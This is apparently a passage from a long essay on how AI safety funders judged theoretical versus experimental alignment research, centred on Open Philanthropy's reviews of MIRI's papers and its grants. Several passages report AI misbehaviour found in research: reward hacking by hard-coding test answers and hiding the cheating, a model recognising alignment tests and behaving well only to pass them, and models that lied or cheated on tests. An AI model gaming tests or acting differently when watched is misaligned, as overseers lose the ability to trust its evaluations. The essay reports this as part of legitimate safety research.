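The same few people also kept serving as evaluators. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has evaluated grants for both funds and for Lightspeed Grants. Mowshowitz helped run a prize and has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They know theoretical work far better than most machine learning professors do, but an applicant to two funds that share an evaluator doesn't get two independent chances.

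For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund looked like a large new alternative. It started in February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, across many causes. It also used regranting on a large scale. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received money they had planned on. Grantees who had been paid had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks while it decided how far to raise its funding standards.

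The shortage of money was clear by the following summer. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* invited applications from individuals as well as nonprofits, with Tallinn as the main funder and about five evaluators chosen for their general reasoning ability and their networks. Applicants submitted about 600 requests for a total of roughly $150 million. One evaluator found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the standard of earlier rounds, but expected the round to pay out only $5–10 million, so some of them would go unfunded. In 2021, by contrast, Mowshowitz had been able to fund everything he thought worth funding.

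In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding with its money. These included the possible moral status of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and organisations connected with the rationality community around LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which hosts the sites where most forum-native work appears, lost its largest source of funds, although the decision was not aimed at agent foundations. Tallinn made up part of the loss. Lightcone's recommended funding in the 2025 round was $1.31 million, including a $500,000 matching pledge.

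Since then some of the smaller channels have grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, although $6–12 million of that was for rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Habryka also launched Lightcone Commons, which offers a similar procedure to any large donor and gives nobody a veto over another donor's grants. Its tentative list of first-round funding included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Its evaluators included Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. On the advice of people who had spent decades on theory, some of Moskovitz's money could go to applicants his own foundation would not consider.

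Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink Coefficient Giving's budget and alternative sources of funding at the same time.

### Whether these funds came to prefer legible applicants

After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz warned publicly that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure rewarded applicants who asked for a lot of money and told a legible story linking them to credible people. When he returned in 2024, many applicants were doing this. He adjusted his ratings to counter oversized requests and gave higher ratings to organisations that other funders would find hard to understand. He gave lower ratings to large contributions to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, because everyone already knew its work was good. He did the same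 for MIRI, whose cause he now considered "highly legible".

Mowshowitz also changed his criteria for theoretical work. He still supported some agent foundations research, but gave it less emphasis than in 2021 because he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon, leaving less time for slow research to produce useful results. A reviewer could understand a proposal perfectly and still make this judgement about its value. He also said it was hard to find the nerve to back "a bunch of abstract math" on the chance that it would change the world. Organisations that return for more money face constant pressure to show results and get hardly any reward for an exceptional success.

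The number of applications has probably done more damage than anyone's preferences. The fund asked recommenders for 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes for each of the roughly 200 proposals that reached them in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. A recommender in that round reported in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that he had probably read no application in full, and that colleagues often worked from AI summaries. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. Many people also spent far longer than 30 hours. Mowshowitz said in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had sometimes spent several times that, but that the process was "clearly breaking down" anyway.

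Recommenders this short of time look for shortcuts. Mowshowitz was most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an excellent piece of work himself. He admitted that this favoured insiders. A theorist whom the evaluators have followed for years benefits because they don't need to reconstruct her ideas from a form. An unknown theorist with an equally good idea may do worse with these funds than with a university panel, which would at least read her proposal. The funds seem to have protected a small group of theorists their evaluators already knew, and there is much less evidence that they found new ones.

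The Long-Term Future Fund, which took applications from anyone, was probably the best route for a newcomer, but institutional support may have helped even there. *The grant decision boundary* describes applications close to the fund's cut-off, including a policy project with respected mentors "in an academic setting" and a $40,000 request from a doctoral student with posts at leading institutions. These descriptions are weak evidence that the fund preferred applicants with institutional support, since a fund protecting applicants' identities can describe their credentials more easily than their ideas.

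The institutional friction that helped close the Long-Term Future Fund had also affected its grant decisions. The manager who announced the closure wrote that he had gradually adjusted what he was willing to consider to suit the Centre for Effective Altruism, the larger charity that housed the fund. As a result, an applicant could miss out on funding even if the manager understood and liked her idea.

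The two successors have chosen different remedies. EA Funds now has full-time staff for its Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and most to achieve little or nothing. The outgoing manager doubts that full-time grantmakers can easily develop the deep knowledge needed to back overlooked or "low status" ideas. Mowshowitz prefers the rule at Lightcone Commons, which lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. A theorist there needs only one knowledgeable evaluator with money to direct, but her application may go unread if no evaluator in the round follows her subject.

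## The views that the preference was justified or not strict enough

Many researchers think funders were right to prefer experiments. They argue that people who work without feedback from real systems cannot tell their mistakes from their insights, and neither can their donors. An academic critic thought safety funders trusted their own judgement too much and did without the checks that other sciences use.

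### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Four years before his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it.

The institute wanted a theory of how to give a vastly superhuman AI a goal it could safely pursue without limit. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had produced a formal argument that some goal was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still thought that switching the system on would end in catastrophe more than 90 per cent of the time. The proof might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the system might misunderstand the world in a way nobody noticed until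 it had started changing things. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky's main intuition was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

He also saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's idea of "friendly" goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless, since so little was known about how AI would develop. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best and lets the driver decide. People could then experiment with the tool before trusting a system to act by itself.

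Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided feedback on its performance. It published little for its size, and its staff seemed busier with blog posts and rationality training than with theory. He suggested that it seek endorsements from impressive outsiders, or make small inventions whose value anyone could recognise. Such an invention would show that the staff were capable, but it would provide little evidence about whether their theory was right.

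Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent, even if a tool "sounds safer". A systems administrator added that he routinely writes programs to answer a question, then lets them act without him once they prove reliable.

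The administrator's experience was a better guide than Google Maps, because companies did turn language models into agents. Karnofsky's doubts about relevance have held up better, because today's developers train networks on human writing and then shape the result, rather than writing down a goal and proving it safe. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude depends on the model already understanding concepts such as "helpful". A theorist can still reply that more capable systems may come to resemble ideal agents.

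In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky rejected the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation. This is consistent with his later enthusiasm for bets that would probably fail, because a funder can accept a one-in-ten chance and refuse a one-in-a-billion chance. However, the funder must be able to tell the two apart, and without feedback it has little evidence for doing so.

### Feedback from real systems

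By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalled that alignment research around 2016 was almost all conceptual because the available AI systems were too weak to be interesting. Open Philanthropy had "very little measurable output" to judge the work it supported. His attitude then was that it would fund alignment research, "but I'm not expecting much from it". He now wants to "shovel money into it", because researchers can try an idea and see whether it worked.

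One of Karnofsky's examples concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to appear to have done a task. A model asked for an app might write code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Researchers tried telling a model during training that this was acceptable, then telling it the opposite once people were using it. This apparently helped somewhat, perhaps because the training no longer taught the model to disobey. He acknowledged that a model may learn to hide its cheating, but thought current models were unreliable enough for researchers to set an upper bound on how much cheating they miss.

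Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which does a lot of this research, because his wife is its president and a co-founder. His recollection of Open Philanthropy is harder to discount because it doesn't flatter him. It also complicates the claim that funders paid only for work they could evaluate, since his organisation supported conceptual work that he expected to achieve little.

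Experimenters have provided some of the best evidence that researchers fool themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes what went wrong with the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, measuring how accurately the interpretable parts reproduced a network's original signals and how few parts were needed. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about the tool's usefulness.

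The team learned more when it tested the tool on a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The tools helped uncover things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that they did not justify the field's level of investment.

Any reviewer could have read the original scores off a graph, so the research was easy to assess even though the team was learning little from it. The argument for feedback therefore supports only experiments whose results would change a researcher's mind about the eventual goal. A funder that asked only for measurements could have paid for a lot of the wrong work.

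Google DeepMind's team is sceptical of "ungrounded long-term bets". It recommends limiting open-ended exploration (it aims for two weeks) and then finding an objective task that could show the idea to be wrong. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. This is a good argument against asking researchers to forecast their impact, but a weaker one against asking for a test, since Newton's theory made predictions about the planets that could have failed. It is hard to think of a similar test for a definition of trust between an agent and its successor.

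### Systems that do not exist yet

The usual reply is that the most dangerous AI systems have not been built, so nobody can experiment on them. Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn discussed this difficulty in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) transcribed. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value while the gap between present research and their eventual use remained unknown. "That's exactly my issue though," Karnofsky answered. Theorists have the same problem, because they have no future system to check their definitions against.

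Experimenters have to use today's models as substitutes. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. A sceptic can point out that the original tests had measured the wrong thing, and an experimenter can answer that another experiment revealed the mistake. That experiment could reveal it only because this model already behaved differently when it noticed a test.

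Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks this kind of correction can continue. His essay *Alignment is not solved* lists several early models trained heavily by trial and error that lied or cheated on tests, but concludes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer quotes him arguing that researchers need not succeed at the first attempt, because models improve in steps and safeguards can too. Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time.

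Other critics expect companies to keep training away whatever misbehaviour they can see, so models will look safe whether or not they are. Defenders reply that monitoring, though imperfect, limits how much safer models can look than they are. This disagreement is hard to settle because it is about what the tests miss.

Researchers also disagree about whether findings will carry over to much more capable systems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that they often do, even when new abilities appear abruptly, but he does not want to rely on experiments alone. In the discussion of his *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that people in machine learning base their predictions on 95 per cent empiricism and 5 per cent philosophy, and said he would prefer something closer to half and half. He was discussing predictions rather than research budgets,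 but a funder that agreed with him would want to consult some philosophers.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still considers the underlying problem hard.

AI may now be widening the gap between research that has a score and research that does not. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten kinds of alignment failure and measured how far each method moved a model from its original score toward a perfect one. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Agents that look for a better definition of trust have no such score to aim for, even if they have a proof checker.

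### Dunja's case for academic safeguards

In 2018 a philosopher of science posting as Dunja asked how Open Philanthropy had decided to give MIRI $3.75 million. She accepted that AI safety deserved money, but argued that not every project on an important topic is good, and that the funder seemed to have skipped the usual ways of identifying the good ones. She wanted a panel of experts, since a single reviewer may have biases or blind spots, and she wanted applicants to show their competence, partly through publications. She also favoured an open competition, because the first group to ask for money may not be the best suited to the work, and she wanted the funder to publish its reasons.

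For comparison, she cited the European Research Council's starting grants, which are among the most prestigious in Europe and worth about €1.5 million. She estimated that one normally pays for a team of five for five years, or €300,000 a year. A commenter put MIRI's grant at $1.25 million a year, roughly four times as much. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had given $5.6 million to a new group at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI. Those grants show that Open Philanthropy was not unusually generous to MIRI, but not how it chose whom to fund, which was her question.

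When Dunja wrote to Open Philanthropy, a staff member told her that the decision rested largely on one expert reviewer's reasoning. The organisation did not have the reviewer's permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity. Dunja did not object to anonymity, but thought the funder could have published the reasoning without the name. She persuaded at least one commenter of this who otherwise preferred Open Philanthropy's methods to hers.

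Dunja's defence of panels met more resistance. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy would have used a panel for an ordinary topic in machine learning, but that no relevant group of experts existed for this one. The commenter argued that machine learning researchers knew which techniques would soon work but had no special insight into the behaviour of far more powerful systems, and that people working on the topic had not agreed on how to state its problems. Dunja answered that if nobody could say what would count as progress, it was unclear why the work was worth funding. She added that a crank could make the same excuse.

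She distinguished between whether the evidence is good enough to believe a theory and whether the theory is promising enough to pursue. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. He was too confident and his theory had serious problems, but it offered clear lines of research, and she argued that his critics were wrong to reject it so early. A panel could in principle judge whether a theory is promising in this way. But Wegener's critics included the sort of people who would have sat on a panel in 1912, so the example also shows that experts can ask the wrong question.

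Dunja had missed five of MIRI's conference papers from 2016, and corrected her post when she learned of them. In much of computer science, conferences matter at least as much as journals. One commenter's rough comparison suggested that MIRI published about as many reviewed papers per person as Norwegian computer scientists, who published between half a paper and one paper a year. Another noted that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish. Dunja wanted some sign that other scientists found the work useful, but she did not insist on a large number of papers.

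She also suggested funding groups for an initial five years, renewing only if they met agreed milestones, and splitting the money between two groups. A commenter predicted that an open call would lead existing teams to relabel their existing work, and preferred long private conversations with promising groups. Private conversations avoid that problem but leave out anyone the funder does not know, which Dunja compared to a "buddy system".

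A panel's effect on theory depends on how it combines its members' opinions. The illustrative reviewer described earlier scores legible work with an error of 0.5 and illegible work with an error of 2. If three such reviewers err independently, averaging their scores divides the error by √3.

| Who decides | Legible proposals funded | Illegible proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.2% | 1.3% |
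| Three reviewers who average their scores | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Three reviewers who must each approve | 5.8% | 0.004% |

Averaging would therefore help theorists a great deal, while giving every member a veto would exclude almost all of them. As with having several funders, the benefit shrinks if the reviewers have the same training. Dunja's safeguards could strengthen or weaken the preference for experiments, depending on whom the funder invited and how they voted.

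### Where the four views part

| Disputed point | Funders pushed research towards machine learning | Funders protected unusual research | The preference was justified | Funders were not strict enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could funders judge unfamiliar theory? | Often not, so they undervalued it | Yes, if they relied on people who knew it | Hardly anyone could, without feedback | A suitable panel could judge its promise |
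| What did their criteria reward? | Visible results | Unusual ideas from people they trusted | Work that could be seen to fail | One reviewer's opinion, for reasons nobody could inspect |
| Can one person's discretion replace peer review? | Only with deep knowledge of the subject | Yes, and it allows bolder choices | Only if results can correct that person | No |
| Did money cause the shift? | Yes, at least partly | No, it slowed the shift | Better models were the main cause | Dunja took no position |

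People can combine these answers. Someone might think that Open Philanthropy judged theory badly, that a panel would have done worse, and that language models would have drawn most researchers to experiments anyway.

The funders' reviews and calls for proposals can show what they understood and what they asked for. The effect of their money is harder to establish, because budgets grew in the same years that models became more interesting to study. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful comparison because a company was paying its researchers when it turned to practical tests. The team said it did so because models had improved and results had been disappointing.

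## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's theoretical work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, and its staff doubted that they could judge agent foundations research on their own. They commissioned academics to review MIRI's papers, asked MIRI to predict the verdicts, and published much of what they received. This seems to be the most fully documented attempt by an AI safety funder to assess theory that outsiders find hard to follow.

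### The set-up of the review

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, since a larger grant would mostly pay for more people like them. This also made the sample less likely to include work MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, who was one of the reviewers.

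Each of the four written papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers, usually two to a paper. One paper on formal logic had a single outside reviewer because people with the right background were so hard to find. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the unwritten result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks of a recommender for a whole round. The advisers then spent a day comparing impressions with the three people responsible for the decision: Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

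Nobody asked the reviewers to rate machine learning papers on the same scale, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether they would have rated experimental work more highly. The advisers were also not neutral between theoretical and machine learning work. MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant that all four had recently co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which laid out a research agenda based on machine learning.

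### What the reviewers thought of the papers

The paper that impressed people, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, bears on the problem of how a program can trust its successor. Löb's theorem prevents a program from simply accepting whatever its next version proves from the same assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by letting each version assume slightly more than the next. A program that can be upgraded ten times approves a version that can be upgraded nine times, and so on. Each extra upgrade requires one more assumption that a certain kind of enormous infinite set exists. They implemented the scheme in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

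In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. Both advisers who read the paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality. They had clearer views on its importance, which they mostly doubted because they expected advanced AI to rely more on learned or heuristic reasoning than on proofs. One rated it less promising than most safety research, and the other rated it about as promising as other proposals.

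The other two finished papers dealt with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. One reviewer gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Standard probability theory gives the claim that this digit is 7 a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is already determined, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated it would say about 1 in 10. *Inductive Coherence* described a procedure whose probabilities improve with computing time and respect logical relationships, so that claims it has identified as incompatible never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. One outside reviewer objected that the procedure was extremely slow, that a user probably could not tell how close an early answer was to the final one, and that the paper gave no good reason to want these particular properties. The other was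 "not extremely impressed" but called the paper's significance largely a subjective question.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* received the harshest reviews. It is about learning from patterns when the answers take longer and longer to arrive, as happens when they come from increasingly long computations. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof that could probably be fixed, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up properly in a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity would need a day or two. The first reviewer also cited earlier work that allowed unbounded delays, while the second knew of none. Expert estimates of difficulty seem to have been noisy even for this paper, where the work was easiest to check because the mathematics was close to the reviewers'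 own field.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers about the difficulty of MIRI's work, along with its novelty, significance and clarity. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in advance to measuring progress by difficulty. In an email that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people could really use in a safe AI system would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He may be right about how conceptual progress looks from outside, but his argument makes a reviewer's job nearly impossible, because the reviewer can't tell from a result's difficulty whether it is profound or confused.

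The advisers' reviews also contain some of the best evidence that experts prefer work like their own. One adviser compared *Inductive Coherence* unfavourably with double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had used the correction to improve the performance of modern systems, and the adviser gave this as an example of what good research in the area should look like by default. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. But the adviser also argued that *Inductive Coherence* guarantees good behaviour eventually, given enough computing time, while safety depends on what a system does when it stops computing and acts.

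Overall, the reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' discussion by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, which supports their doubts about the work's relevance. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be quite valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

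### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Before the review, MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered adding $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal.

Some of the reasons for supporting MIRI resembled those in Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving. Staff thought they might be wrong about MIRI, since few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and that if so, supporting it could be very valuable. They noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. This would make sense if the work takes long study to appreciate, although Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI. Traditional funders were unlikely to pay for such research, so Open Philanthropy's money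 would make more difference there than in a field with many donors. Staff also wanted some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches and would look for ways those approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that were unrelated to the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

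Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could have defended any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount partly because it best conveyed their attitude. It was similar to what they expected to give their better academic grantees, although they didn't think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as those academics' work.

Open Philanthropy also said what MIRI would probably need to show after two years to keep its funding: a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of its theory, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. This made ease of evaluation an explicit condition of renewal. MIRI had already announced a machine learning agenda in May 2016, and the condition rewarded success at it, even though Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that MIRI had much advantage in ordinary machine learning. The staff also had an intuition, which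 they did not defend at length, that safety research works best when closely combined with cutting-edge machine learning.

### MIRI's prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to estimate how likely reviewers were to call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". Soares, who led MIRI at the time, sent estimates but warned that he had not thought hard about them.

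| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | Both outside reviewers were critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* (Vanessa Kosoy's draft) | 25% | Opinions were very mixed |

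His percentages add up to an expected 0.6 "good" verdicts from the four papers, so the outside reviewers were, if anything, slightly kinder than he had predicted. He had rated another paper's chances at above 40 per cent, but it was not among those reviewed. He was wrong about the flaws in *Asymptotic Convergence*, having said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. He later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

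More broadly, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is true, bad reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose somebody thinks MIRI's research has an even chance of being good, and that reviewers dislike 95 per cent of poor theory and 80 per cent of good theory. A bad review should then lower that chance only from 50 to 46 per cent. If reviewers dislike just half of good theory, the chance should fall to about a third. These figures are invented, but they show that the significance of a bad review depends heavily on how well reviewers can recognise good theory, which the review could not measure.

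The prediction therefore does weaken the test, but it also gave outsiders less reason to believe MIRI. A group doing poor research would find it convenient to predict bad reviews however good its research was. Soares reduced this problem by saying he would be very surprised if an adviser understood precisely why MIRI considered logical uncertainty important, understood *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought the paper irrelevant. That did not clearly happen. The adviser who reviewed the paper thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged a result they did not understand, and the adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was not entirely sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind.

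Soares said this was partly because "inchoate mathematical intuitions" are hard to explain, and hoped that a record of solved and unsolved problems would eventually make them easier to judge. But Dewey had spent about 100 hours on those intuitions and talked to MIRI's staff many times. If a sympathetic specialist could not find a convincing case in that time, the case was either unusually hard to communicate or not very strong, and few funders could spend another 100 hours finding out which.

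Soares agreed with many of the individual criticisms, including that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own. He thought the main disagreements were about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The advisers could understand both questions and still answer them differently from MIRI, so they did not give MIRI low marks for relevance only because its work was hard to understand.

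In its public response, MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and their criticisms reasonable. But it thought the two papers on logical uncertainty had been important steps, because they had led directly to the fifth result, which had not been written up. If reviewers had missed this, either MIRI had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

### Logical induction

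Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI released the fifth result later in 2016, in the paper *Logical Induction*. The paper treats beliefs as prices to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or disproved.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market with a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

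Suppose a market trades ten shares on one distant digit of π, one for each possible value, and each share pays $1 if its value is correct. If their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one of each, pay out $1 when somebody calculates the digit, and keep 10 cents. Or suppose the market prices the claim "this digit is 7" at 5 cents for every distant digit. If about a tenth of those digits are sevens, a trader who keeps buying makes about 5 cents per share on average. Either trader could repeat this for ever, so a market that obeys the rule must eventually stop setting such prices.

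Getting rid of the first bargain makes the probabilities consistent with logic, which was the goal of *Inductive Coherence*, and getting rid of the second makes them follow patterns, which was the goal of *Asymptotic Convergence*. According to Soares, the simplest methods for these two goals had turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can satisfy the rule, though it would be far too slow to use. They also proved that such a program comes to trust its own later beliefs, which is some progress on the problem of trusting a successor. Their guarantees still concern what happens eventually, so the adviser's complaint about *Inductive Coherence* applies to this result too.

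In the same review, that adviser nevertheless wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling two ideas of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself and might lead to something more exciting. So a sceptical outsider could see a promising question in work that was otherwise hard to appreciate. The review gave little weight to such questions because it mostly assessed papers one at a time.

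### The 2017 reversal

In October 2017, about a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual rate was two and a half times that of the first grant, and the total was more than the $3 million Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner than planned. It had since funded several other groups in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. More importantly, it had received a very positive review of *Logical Induction* from a machine learning researcher. This researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. Staff had previously found nobody who met all three conditions to a similar extent and was comparably excited about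 MIRI's technical work. This reviewer was the anonymous expert in Dunja's complaint.

None of the three conditions concerns expertise in mathematical logic or the foundations of probability, the subjects closest to the paper. A logician might have been a better judge of whether the result was new and difficult, though a machine learning researcher was perhaps better placed to judge whether it could matter for AI, which had been the bigger doubt in 2016. But Open Philanthropy's advisers already included well-regarded machine learning researchers who cared about safety, and on balance their opinions left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

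How much one favourable review should count depends on how many people gave an opinion. In the invented figures above, reviewers like 20 per cent of good theory and 5 per cent of poor theory. If Open Philanthropy had consulted one person and that person was enthusiastic, the chance that the work was good would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. If it had consulted ten people, working independently, and only one was enthusiastic, the chance would fall slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many comparable researchers had read *Logical Induction*.

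Open Philanthropy concluded only that there was now a much more robust case for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. In hits-based giving, that can be enough to justify a grant, so Open Philanthropy didn't need to believe that MIRI was probably right. Staff also said that they would not generally make such a large grant to a laboratory based on one review, and that MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views and history contributed to the decision.

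The money also depended on other donors. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains that the increase was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. The theorists therefore had to keep convincing donors who had never commissioned a technical review.

### The committee and the later grants

Open Philanthropy used a committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers to set the size of the next two general grants. Members read and discussed material from several large grantees in the effective altruism community, then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It avoided majority and consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, according to its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019). A member who thought highly of MIRI could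 therefore raise its grant without persuading the others.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Purpose | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year | The technical review and MIRI's other contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support for three years | About half of MIRI's expected budget |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Helping programmers and other technical people move into AI safety | The project's needs |
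| 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support for two years | The committee's average |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support for two years | The committee's average |

The grants total about $14.8 million. Open Philanthropy wrote in both *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and its 2020 grant page that its view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little. Neither mentions a new technical review. The 2020 grant was 15 times as large as the one that followed Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research.

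Averaging protected individual opinions but could not make up for missing information. Open Philanthropy admitted that it oversaw and vetted these grantees less than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. This matters particularly for theory, because a donor who can't judge MIRI's papers might reasonably take a large grant as a sign that someone else has judged them.

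By 2020 MIRI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the previous one would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. About $6.24 million of the new grant was to come from Open Philanthropy's main funders, and the other $1.46 million from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, and other funders covered Delo's share.

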